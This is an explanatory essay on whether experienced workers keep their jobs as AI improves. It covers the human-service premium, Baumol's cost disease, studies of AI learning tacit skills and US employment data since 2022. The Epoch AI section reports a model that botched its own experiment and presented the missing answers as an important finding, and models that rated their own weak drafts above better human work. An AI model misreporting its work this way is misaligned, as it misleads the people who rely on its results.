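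These are good reasons to keep people in charge, but they favor whoever has the right to decide, such as the patient, the voter or a newly appointed judge, whether or not that person is experienced. Most employees also work toward goals that an employer or client has chosen, so few jobs depend on decisions of this kind.

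## The case that people will want human service

Experience protects a worker's job only while it makes her better than a machine at something. Customers may also want a person when the machine is just as good, and some will pay extra for one, which economists could call a human premium. Susskind doubts that any task will stay beyond the ability of machines, but he still expects some paid work to survive because of this preference. He argues that people sometimes value the process of doing a task for its own sake, separately from the outcome.

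### Why buyers may prefer a person

Some of Susskind's reasons are aesthetic. Visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire both the ceiling and the fact that a man painted it. A hand-tailored suit has a similar but more ordinary appeal.

Other reasons concern achievement, and chess is his main example. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov wondered whether professional tournaments would survive once the best player in the world was a machine. They did, and by the end of 2022 the New York Times reported that chess was more popular than at any time since Bobby Fischer played Boris Spassky for the world title in 1972. Spectators want to see how far a human mind can go, just as most would rather watch the fastest sprinters than a race between two robots. But chess is a better example of lasting interest than of lasting employment, because few players make a living from it.

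Empathy is the reason that could matter for the most jobs. Susskind distinguishes understanding what another person feels from sharing some of that feeling. Machines are becoming good at understanding, and some can already tell a genuine smile from a polite one better than people can. He sees no progress towards machines that share feelings, and expects none unless someone builds a conscious machine. If a dying patient wants company from someone who is moved by her suffering, a machine that says all the right things does not give her that. Teachers, priests and psychologists sometimes meet the same need.

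Susskind also thinks professionals use this argument far too often. Cashiers were friendly and accountants offered a personal touch, but many customers switched to self-checkout and tax software because they only wanted to pay for their groceries or file a return. A useful test is whether the customer would still want a person if a machine produced the same result. By that test, people want a human for much of a hospice nurse's work but little of a bookkeeper's.

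Even in a hospice, patients cannot see what a nurse feels, and a nurse at the end of a long shift may not feel much. The argument that people will want human service for its empathy therefore depends on them caring whether the empathy is real. Not everyone does, since some people already confide in companion chatbots.

### Decisions that people think a human should make

Susskind treats moral reasons separately, because someone can believe that a person ought to do a task without preferring human service. A defendant might gladly accept a quick verdict from a machine, while other citizens think it wrong for a machine to send anyone to prison. People make similar objections to machines firing weapons or making life-or-death medical decisions.

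They give different reasons for this. Some follow Immanuel Kant and think that only rational beings can make moral judgments and that a machine could at most imitate them. Others say that only a person can be held responsible for a decision. The philosopher John Tasioulas sees a kind of solidarity in one person judging another, since both are rational beings and the judge could have been the one on trial.

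Some governments have written such views into law. Under the Italian Parliament's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), in force since October 2025, AI can support diagnosis and the choice of treatment, but a medical professional always makes the decision. Patients also have a right to know when AI is involved. According to Orrick's *Italy's Comprehensive New AI Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, AI may help with court administration, but only a judge may interpret the law, assess the facts or issue a ruling. Public officials also remain responsible for the decisions of their offices. Baker Botts' *Italy's AI Law*, another law firm's summary, adds that lawyers and other professionals may use AI only in a supporting role and must tell their clients about it.

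These rules guarantee that a person decides, but not how many people are employed to do so. Suppose ten doctors each diagnose 20 patients a day. If AI prepared each case so that a diagnosis took a third of the time, four doctors could diagnose the same 200 patients, and the hospital would still be obeying the law. The rules also don't ensure that the person thinks hard about each case. Italy does not require people who use AI in criminal justice to have any training in it, according to the *AI Justice Atlas* from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government.

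Moral support for such rules could also weaken. Some people want human judges because they expect them to make fairer decisions or explain them better, but a machine might one day do both better. Doctors, for example, often explain a diagnosis by appealing to intuition, and a machine could give a clearer account. Susskind thinks the moral case is secure only for people who would insist on a human however much better the machine became, and he expects better machines to test their conviction too.

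### Imas's argument about spending

Imas, now director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind, uses people's preference for human service to predict where jobs will go. He argues that as AI makes more goods cheaply, prices fall and real incomes rise, meaning that the same pay buys more. People who already have enough goods spend much of the gain on other things, and richer households tend to choose things whose value depends partly on a person providing them, such as restaurant meals, private lessons or therapy. Spending and jobs then move into these goods and services, which he calls the relational sector.

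Imas thinks demand for human service is harder to satisfy than demand for food, and draws on the philosopher René Girard, who argued that people want things partly because others want them. Since that desire depends on comparison, it has no natural limit. A family may be content with one good washing machine, but if the neighbors hire a tutor for an hour a week, the family may want a tutor for two hours.

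As evidence, Imas notes that in 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and that the gap was wider for eating out, entertainment and education. He also cites the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer households spend a larger share of their money on things that take a lot of labor to produce.

By his count, education, care, hospitality, therapy and various local services already employ nearly 50 million Americans. He counts whole sectors, so the figure presumably includes hospital billing clerks and hotel laundry workers, and few customers would pay extra for a human to do those jobs.

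Imas claims only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy, not that workers' share of national income will hold up. He also thinks the argument fits rich countries best, and worries about poorer ones that depend on making goods for them.

### A household with cheaper goods

A simple example shows how the shift would work. A household spends $60 of every $100 on goods and $40 on human services. Automation then cuts the price of goods by three quarters, so the goods it used to buy for $60 cost $15. The household buys a third more of them and pays

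$$60 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{4}{3} = 20$$

That leaves $80 for human services, twice as much as before. If their price has not changed, the household can buy twice as many hours. If the price has doubled, the household can buy the same number of hours as before, and the people who provide them earn twice as much.

The result depends heavily on how many more goods the household buys.

| Goods bought, compared with before | Spent on goods | Left for human services |
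|---|---|---|
| A third more | $20 | $80 |
| 82% more | $27 | $73 |
| Four times as many | $60 | $40 |
| Five times as many | $75 | $25 |

In the second row, the household buys 82% more of both goods and services. Service providers earn more in this case too, because services did not get cheaper and the household still wants them in the same proportion to goods. But if the household responds to low prices by buying four times as many goods, it still spends $60 on them, and service providers earn no more than before.

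The example also assumes that the household still has $100, but someone in it may have worked in the automated industry. If its income falls to $50 and it spends $20 on goods, it has only $30 for services, less than it spent before goods became cheap. Imas has described how an economy could shrink if displaced workers had no money and the owners of the machines already had everything they wanted. He now thinks the second condition is unlikely, because people who compete for status keep finding things to want.

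The example also assumes that no new machine-made goods appear and that the household still wants services from people. If the household spent $30 on a new gadget or entertainment, it would have $50 left for services instead of $80. The economist Philip Trammell's main objection to Imas is that people have kept spending their money on new products in this way.

### What past shifts in spending show

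Imas relies on a study of how workers moved between farming, manufacturing and services as countries grew richer. The movement has two main causes. People buy a different mix of things as they get richer, even if prices stay the same (the income effect), and they also change what they buy when some things become cheaper relative to others (the price effect).

Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, fitted a model of household spending to postwar data from 39 countries and calculated how much of the shift in jobs between sectors could be explained by income changes and how much by price changes. Price changes alone accounted for 27% of the variation over time that the model predicted in the number of service jobs relative to factory jobs, and only 2% for farm jobs relative to factory jobs. Incomes and prices changed together, so their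 effects overlap. The study attributed all of the overlap to prices, which left income effects with at least 73% of the shift. Imas's figure of over 75% comes from the 2019 version of the paper.

The estimate depends on the countries studied and the model used. In the richer countries alone, price changes explained 36% of the shift from factory to service jobs. The economist Timo Boppart, who studied the United States with a different model, found that price changes and rising incomes were about equally important.

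In the same study's data on American households, a household with 10% more to spend buys about 12% more services, 8% more manufactured goods and not quite 4% more farm products if prices stay the same. Spending shifts toward services fairly gently as budgets grow. If this pattern held, a household that spent $40 of its $100 budget on services and then doubled its budget would spend about $92 of the $200 on them, raising their share from 40% to 46%.

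The bigger problem for Imas's argument is that "services" includes banking, insurance and phone contracts as well as nursing and haircuts, and many customers would be happy never to speak to anyone at their bank. Services employed more people as countries grew richer partly because machines could not yet do the work. The study is good evidence that people want different things as they get richer, but it did not test whether they want a person to provide them.

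### Baumol's cost disease

Services that machines cannot speed up tend to become expensive. Baumol (1967) explained why in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, using the example of a horn quintet. Five musicians playing for half an hour put in two and a half hours of work, and nobody wants them to save time by playing faster. But someone buying an air conditioner does not care how little labor went into it.

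Suppose that factory workers' productivity and pay both rise by 2% a year. Each worker costs more but produces more, so the labor cost of an air conditioner stays the same. Orchestras have to raise pay at about the same rate or their musicians will eventually find other work. The musicians don't produce any more music, so the cost of a concert rises by about 2% a year and doubles in about 35 years. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, though its cause is rising productivity in other industries.

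Imas calls cost disease "a feature, not a bug" in an economy with advanced AI, and credits the point to Saffron Huang. Customers' rising bills pay workers' wages, and jobs would concentrate in the work that machines can't speed up.

Baumol's predictions were more mixed. If people keep buying as many lessons and concerts relative to goods, a growing share of workers has to move into providing them. But he expected some services to become luxuries or disappear if customers were sensitive to price. By 1967 this had already happened to made-to-measure clothes and large houses that needed many servants. He thought amateurs would take over some other services, and that theaters might need donations to survive, as hospitals and private colleges already did.

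For many of the jobs on Imas's list, public funding may matter as much as what people want. Parents may want a teacher for every 15 children, but if taxpayers will only fund one for every 30, half of those teaching jobs won't exist. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* discusses a related problem, that poorer households can no longer afford personal services as prices rise and incomes become more unequal.

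Baumol's list of work that resists automation also shows how hard such lists are to get right. He included retailing, which he thought could not keep raising its productivity because it was essentially a service. Shops have since installed self-checkouts, and many customers buy online without dealing with a shop worker.

### When machines keep getting better

People can switch to machines even if their preference for human service never weakens. Suppose a patient will pay up to $40 more to see a human doctor than to get an equally good diagnosis from a machine. If the doctor charges $100 and the machine costs $70, the patient sees the doctor. If the machine's price falls to $10, the difference is $90 and the patient uses the machine, despite liking the doctor as much as ever. A machine that made fewer mistakes would have the same effect. Cost disease widens the price gap further by raising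 the doctor's fee while the machine gets cheaper.

Tastes can also change. The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote in 1979 that a program could not compose like the great composers without first living in the world and feeling loneliness, grief and joy. Susskind suggests, however, that listeners might one day value a machine's music because it draws on the recorded experience of far more people than any composer could meet.

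Imas replies that in some work the person is part of what the customer is buying, so a better machine is not a closer substitute. For example, a stronger chess program is no better a substitute for the human world championship. Cheap machine-made copies could even make human work more desirable by making it comparatively rare.

Past automation seems to contradict him, since factories drove most weavers and cabinetmakers out of business. He answers that families were short of money then and a cheap shirt met their main need. Once the basics cost very little, he expects people to have enough left to pay for the human version. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about people far richer than most households are now, and it depends on the savings reaching them.

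His reply is convincing for live performance, childcare and comforting the sick, but much weaker for tax returns, contracts and software, where clients mainly want a correct result. Many knowledge workers produce things like these, so they could lose their jobs even if a growing relational sector created plenty of new ones.

Jobs that combine technical work with human contact could split. A doctor both diagnoses and reassures, and patients who value the reassurance may be content to get it from a nurse, who costs less, and get the diagnosis from a machine.

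### Who would get the relational jobs

In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Collier thinks predictions like Imas's are probably right but dislikes the prospect. Collier expects that if everyone has access to the same machine expertise, people will get relational jobs through whom they know. For examples of life where relationships matter more than work, Collier looks at the court of Louis XIV, rich women in a Midwestern city in the 1980s and working-class Italian Americans in Boston in the 1950s.

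The three groups had little in common except that their members gained respect mainly by belonging rather than through their jobs. All of them put great effort into gossip, enforcing the group's rules and excluding outsiders. In Boston, for instance, boys who did too well at school could expect to be bullied. Collier argues that ordinary paid work offers an escape from this, because a waitress or an office assistant can earn respect from strangers by being good at her job.

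These comparisons are a poor guide to most of the work Imas has in mind. The courtiers and the rich women were not selling their company to the public, and the Bostonians worked blue-collar jobs that meant little to them. Hospitals and schools hire strangers based on their qualifications, and a good nurse can earn the kind of respect Collier values. The worry is more realistic for personal chefs, private tutors and others who work for a few wealthy families, where an introduction from the right person may count for more than skill.

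## Can AI learn what experienced workers know?

The preference for dealing with a person protects a hospice nurse's job much better than an auditor's. In most knowledge work, experienced people will keep their advantage only if AI cannot learn what they know. Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell, but this no longer shows that AI cannot learn what they know, because a model can learn from records of skilled work.

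### How a model learns a rule that nobody wrote down

Suppose that in 100 of a company's saved support chats, a customer cannot log in. In 80 of them, the agent sends password reset instructions. In the other 20, the agent first asks what has changed since the customer last logged in. A model that learns to predict the agents' replies will ask that question about 20% of the time.

Suppose that the company's best agents wrote those 20 chats, and the company counts each chat four times. The question then has a weight of 20 × 4 = 80, equal to the weight of the instructions, so the model asks it half the time. The best agents may never have told anyone that they ask first, and may not know that they do.

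In general, training adjusts the model to make this sum as small as possible:

$$-\sum_i w_i \log p(\text{reply}_i \mid \text{chat so far}_i)$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to the reply the agent wrote, and *w* is the weight of that example. Training penalizes the model more for giving a good agent's reply a low probability, so the model moves toward the good agents' habits.

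Companies can collect such examples while people work. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) lists several sources, including drafts that senior staff correct and actions by AI agents that they approve. When an accountant rewrites two lines of an AI draft, her firm gets a before-and-after example of her judgment, though not her reason for the change. Nobody has measured how quickly expertise passes into AI this way, and Catrinescu treats this speed as the least certain number in the model.

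A model can only learn from what the records contain. Support chats are unusually good records to learn from because they contain nearly everything the customer and the agent tell each other.

### The call-center study

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied what happened when a company did this. Their data cover 5,172 chat agents, most of them in the Philippines, who gave technical support to small American businesses for a large software company. Agents spent most of each chat, which averaged about 40 minutes, working out what was wrong.

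The AI tool used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The tool's developer trained the model further on past chats and their outcomes, giving extra weight to chats by top performers. The tool suggested replies during chats and linked to the company's technical documents. Only the agent saw the suggestions, and she could use, edit or ignore them. If the tool had too few examples of a problem, it suggested nothing.

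The company introduced it mainly in the fall of 2020 and the following winter. Agents needed a three-hour training session first, and only two people taught the sessions, so colleagues on the same team started at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare agents who had the tool with agents who did not have it yet:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{with AI}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{without AI}}$$

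The second bracket removes changes that affected everyone, such as a busy tax season. The data include about 3 million chats, 1.2 million of them from after agents got the tool, which went to 1,636 agents.

Agents solved 2.0 problems an hour before they got the tool and 2.5 after. Some of that gain came from practice and other changes over the same months. After allowing for these, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the tool added 0.30 problems an hour, or 15%. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved hardly changed.

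The tool helped less skilled and less experienced agents most, raising the number of problems they solved an hour by 30%. Agents with two months' experience who used it did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled and experienced agents gained little speed, and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

Several findings suggest that the tool passed on the know-how of good agents. Weaker agents began to write more like the strongest ones. When the tool broke down, agents still worked faster than they had before they got it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. The tool helped most with moderately rare problems. A veteran sees few of these herself and hears about others from colleagues, but a model can learn from the cases of thousands of agents.

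The best agents' results fit this explanation, since they have little to learn from a tool that imitates them. The small fall in quality suggests that the tool's suggestions were slightly worse than their own answers. Even so, they followed the suggestions more and more.

Managers chose who got the tool, so they might have favored people who were already improving. To check this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the date when the first person on each team got access, and found a gain at least as large. An earlier pilot, in which the company randomly picked about half of 50 workers to use the tool, gave similar results. But the data come from one company and do not include pay or hiring. The tool is also several generations old, so the study is better evidence that AI can learn tacit skills than of how much it has learned by now.

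### Later experiments at work

Alibaba ran a stricter test on its shopping site Taobao, where it randomly gave some support agents an assistant that diagnosed customers' problems with returns and refunds and drafted solutions. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Generative AI in Action* that agents who used it worked faster and got better ratings, and that the weakest agents gained most. But their customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days.

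So the assistant improved how agents dealt with customers, but not how often they solved the problem. One possible reason is that every agent already had a searchable library of replies and procedures, including what they needed to know to fix a late refund.

The top fifth of agents got lower ratings when they used the assistant, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. Taobao's agents handle several chats at once, and the best agents spent longer away from each customer when they used the assistant. More of those customers wrote again within ten minutes. Ni and colleagues think the assistant interrupted a routine that was working well, so the decline does not prove that its advice was bad.

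Experiments in other jobs have also found larger gains for weaker workers. According to Catrinescu's summary, AI improved the work of below-average management consultants by 43% and of above-average ones by 17%. It also raised programmers' output by 55%, but the gain was statistically clear only among juniors. Senior programmers used the tool less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention an older kind of AI that suggested where taxi drivers might find passengers and helped the least experienced drivers most.

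A review of more than 100 experiments found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Pairing an experienced worker with AI therefore does not always give the best result. Sometimes the AI slows her down, or she overrules it when it is right.

### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

In these experiments, a person was still in charge. To test whether AI can do experienced people's work by itself, the research group Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It graded the results by hand, using the checklists it would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the model.

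In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026, Hong reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general benchmarks. Two Claude models reached contractor level on one task, analyzing a data center.

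A score of 82% sounds close to success, but every important part of a task has to be right. If a checklist has 20 items and a model passes each with a probability of 0.82, independently of the others, it passes all 20 only

$$0.82^{20} \approx 0.02$$

or 2% of the time. For an even chance it would need to pass each item about 97% of the time. In reality the misses are not independent, because models tend to pass the easy items and fail the hard ones. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, a report on an earlier round, found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

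Many of the failures were errors of judgment. In the November research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. In the earlier round, GPT-6 Astra set up an experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but made a chart too crowded to read easily, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

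The most serious of these failures may be that models rate their own weak drafts above better human ones. A model that can identify a weak draft can easily discard it and try again, but one with this bias cannot check its own work, so someone with good judgment still has to.

The test is a little harder on AI than it first appears, because Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try. Staff now partly automate that step, so it is less surprising that no model met the standard on the remaining tasks. Epoch also set the standard and did the grading itself, and any organization's standard partly reflects its own taste. Research and publishing at one small organization may also be a poor guide to other jobs. On the other hand, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that tests such as the Remote Labor Index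 are too self-contained to show that AI can automate a whole profession, and Epoch's tasks require models to find more of the context themselves.

The scores are rising quickly. In the earlier round, first published by Epoch on October 8, the two leading models both averaged 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, the best average rose 17 points in less than six weeks. Earlier in 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried AI on his own tasks, and it failed all of them. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, he would rather have rewritten the AI's article from scratch than fixed it. He put the chance that AI could write a usable article at 5% by the end of 2026 and 50% by late 2028 or early 2029.

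People gain experience largely by doing a job again and again, and AI may still be bad at learning this way. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test of whether models get better at a complex board game with repeated attempts, and the results suggested that they struggle to. The current leading models are newer than the test and may do better. If they do not, a model that starts out better than a new employee could be behind her after a few months.

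### Persuading strangers

Experienced workers often mention their skill with people first when they explain why AI cannot replace them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested one such skill, persuasion, in nearly 19,000 online conversations. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI model or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated the proposal again. They were not told whether they were talking to an AI or a person. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

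| Persuader | Experience or preparation | Points moved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 past conversations | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About nine years of competition, eight hours of research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours of research, and practice against the AI | 9.7 |
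| AI | Instructions to rely on information | About 14 |

Canvassers who had talked to thousands of people did no better than ordinary people who had won a tournament. The canvassers' skill may depend on voice and manner, which don't come across in a text chat, or long experience may matter less than they think. Coaching let the debaters see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

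The AI won mainly by writing more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to a debater's speed and length, it made about 12 and only tied with the coached debaters. Across all groups, persuaders who made more claims moved opinion more, and the accuracy of the claims hardly mattered. So the AI matched some of the best debaters in the world at their own pace, and its extra advantage came from writing faster and at greater length than experience can teach a person to do.

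The AI also raised more money than human canvassers. Participants talked to the AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence. The researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, so some of its skill came from earlier research that had codified what works.

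Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The experiment also tested only text conversations between strangers. Many experienced workers use their social skills with people they have known for years, such as a client who trusts them or a colleague who is about to quit, and the study is weak evidence about those cases.

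### Seeing and handling

Radiologists learn from thousands of scans, and AI can do the same. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish breast cancer screening trial of about 106,000 women in *The Lancet*. For half of the women, two radiologists read each scan, as is usual in Europe. For the rest, AI software scored the risk, sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas.

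Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI.

In the trial, AI did part of what an experienced second reader used to do. A radiologist still looked at every scan, so the trial does not show that AI could do the work alone. The conditions for learning were good because hospitals keep the scans, and later tests show which women had cancer.

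AI is further behind in manual skill. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid robot using its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That was a proof of concept on a narrow job, and if the figure applies to each part, a robot that handled 500 parts in a shift would fail with about 20 of them. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, published the same month by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

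Manual skills are hard for AI to learn partly because few records of manual work exist. The internet contains millions of bread recipes but almost nothing about how much pressure a baker's hands put on the dough. Robot developers have to create these records, for example by having people operate robots by remote control, and this is much slower than copying text.

### Giving wise advice

Researchers mostly test models' wisdom by asking them for advice on moral problems, and the results depend on what the researchers measure. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025), Americans rated advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from the *New York Times* column The Ethicist.

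*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested whether models give consistent advice. The models were more likely than people to recommend doing nothing. Most of them also leaned toward answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Such a model might answer "no" when someone asks whether to leave a job, and "no" again when she asks whether to stay.

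Both studies used older models, and newer ones may be more consistent. Still, the studies show that a model can sound wise without giving stable advice. Thoughtful writing about hard choices is plentiful, so a model can easily learn to imitate its style. The tests also provide little evidence of whether the advice was good, because nobody tracked what happened to people who might have taken it.

### What blocks the rest

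AI has learned most from experienced people where they leave detailed records and the results of their work are soon clear, as when a support request is solved or a tumor is confirmed. Its remaining shortcomings have different causes, and some will be easier to remove than others.

Missing records are probably the easiest problem to fix, since an employer can record calls, save drafts or put cameras in a workshop. But AI can also reduce the number of new records people create. Programmers used to post more than 200,000 questions a month on Stack Overflow, a forum whose answers helped train the first chatbots. By Catrinescu's figures, they posted 3,862 in December 2025 and about 1,400 in July 2026, largely because they now ask AI, though the decline had begun before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that the same could happen inside a company. If the best agents mostly accept AI suggestions,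 they add fewer new solutions for the next model to learn from.

Experts may also lose skill. Catrinescu describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found growths that can turn into cancer fell from 28.4% before it was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

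Local context is harder to learn because each firm has its own. Catrinescu separates what an AI company can learn from all its customers from what only one firm knows, such as the habits of its regulator or the reasons for a decision in 2019. Access to the firm's email and files would give an AI system some of this knowledge, but some exists only in the memory of people who were there, and it goes out of date as clients and systems change. This gives a firm good reason to keep its long-serving staff, but their local knowledge is worth much less to other employers.

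Better records do not help much when feedback is slow. The company in the login example could give extra weight to its best agents because it knew who they were. A firm choosing a market to enter, or a partner, may not learn for ten years whether it chose well, and by then luck and later decisions have affected the result. Nobody can tell a model which examples to copy, but a veteran has the same difficulty learning from such decisions.

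More training will not make a machine responsible, because responsibility is not a kind of knowledge. But a rule that a person must sign an audit protects newly licensed auditors as much as experienced ones.

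## What has happened to employment since 2022

In the United States, data show no large loss of jobs across the economy, but employment of people in their early twenties has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them. Economists disagree about how much of that fall AI caused.

### The American economy as a whole

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000. But unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) quotes one economist who called the report "a shocker", while *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) quotes another who found it "awesomely strong".

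The job count comes from a monthly survey of about 119,000 employers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), a monthly change has to reach about 122,000 jobs to be statistically significant, meaning too large to be explained by which employers happened to be in the sample. November's loss of 6,000 is therefore hard to tell apart from no change, or even from the gain that economists expected. *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (Brown, 2026) reports monthly changes in 2026 ranging from a loss of 156,000 in February to a gain of 214,000 in March. The three-month average is steadier, and the Economic Policy Institute's *A weakening labor market* puts it at 47,000 jobs a month.

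Unemployment comes from a separate survey of households, and it fell partly because people left the labor force. Over the year the number of unemployed people dropped from 7.8 million to 6.9 million, while the labor force shrank by about 1 million, so the number of people with jobs barely changed. If that million had stayed and looked for work without success, unemployment would have been

$$\frac{6.9 + 1.0}{170.5 + 1.0} \approx 4.6\%$$

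AI had probably not discouraged most of them from looking for work. Carbonaro quotes an economist who points to an aging workforce and lower immigration, which both reduce the number of new jobs the country needs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 448,000 discouraged workers in October, about the same as in August.

Layoffs have been unusually rare. Employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, or 1% of employees, and the four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefits was the lowest on record in early November, Lichtenberg reports. Hiring was also low, at 5.4 million. Economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" labor market, which is comfortable for people who already have jobs but difficult for those who need one.

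AI is also creating some work. Rainey credits heavy investment in AI with helping manufacturing add 13,000 jobs in November. A new job building computer equipment can offset a lost job in an accounts department, so the national total is a poor measure of AI's effect on office work.

### The white-collar shortfall

White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. These figures come from a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, as summarized in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026).

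The report also compares white-collar employment with its growth trend from 2005 to 2019. If that trend had continued, there would now be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. There are about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million, or 4.5%.

Fewer than half of the missing 1.5 million jobs existed in April 2023 and have since disappeared. The other 800,000 are jobs that would have been added if the old trend had continued. That figure assumes the trend would have held without AI, but office employment could have slowed for other reasons. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Companies that hired too many people in 2021 and 2022 would have cut back even without ChatGPT.

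The researchers say that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but are not being hired. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. In the broader economy, the share hardly changed. This is consistent with AI reducing the hiring of beginners, though the average includes the boom years, when employers were unusually willing to hire them.

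Some office employers have started growing again. Professional and business services added 269,000 jobs between October 2025 and October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The sector includes law, accounting and consulting firms, but also temporary agencies and waste collection, so not all of those jobs are in offices. The information sector lost about 33,000 jobs in the three months to October.

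### The Canaries study

Industry totals mix people of all ages and occupations, so they can hide a change that affects only some of them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records to separate workers by age and occupation. The title refers to the birds that warned miners of gas, and young workers in exposed jobs might give a similar early warning. The first version came out in August 2025, and the August 2026 revision extends the data to June 2026.

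The records come from ADP, which runs payroll for firms that together employ more than 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept only firms that appeared in every month from January 2021, so that workers at new ADP customers would not be counted as new jobs. This left between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. The researchers ranked occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' AI exposure scores, using the GPT-4 ratings, and divided them into five groups, or quintiles. Software developers and bookkeeping clerks are among the more exposed, and cleaners and manual laborers are among the least.

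Employment in these firms grew by about 6% across all ages between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% in the most exposed quintile, the occupations where AI can do the most, so there is no sign of mass displacement even there.

Young workers had a very different experience. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs in 2022, there are now 89. If those jobs had kept pace with the less exposed ones, there would be 110. The shortfall is

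$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

or 19%, up from 15% in July 2025.

It would be easy to misread this as a 19% fall in jobs. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. If a graduate who would have become a junior programmer takes a job in a less exposed occupation instead, she lowers one figure and raises the other, and the gap widens twice for one person who is still employed. The exposed quintiles held about 57% of this age group's jobs in 2022, so the overall change was roughly

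$$0.57 \times (-11\%) + 0.43 \times 10\% \approx -2\%$$

That is a small fall, but every older age group grew, and employment of people aged 35 to 40 rose by 11%.

Experienced workers in exposed occupations have had no comparable trouble. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10%. If the cause were simply a problem across these occupations, such as a slump in demand for software, it should have hurt older staff too.

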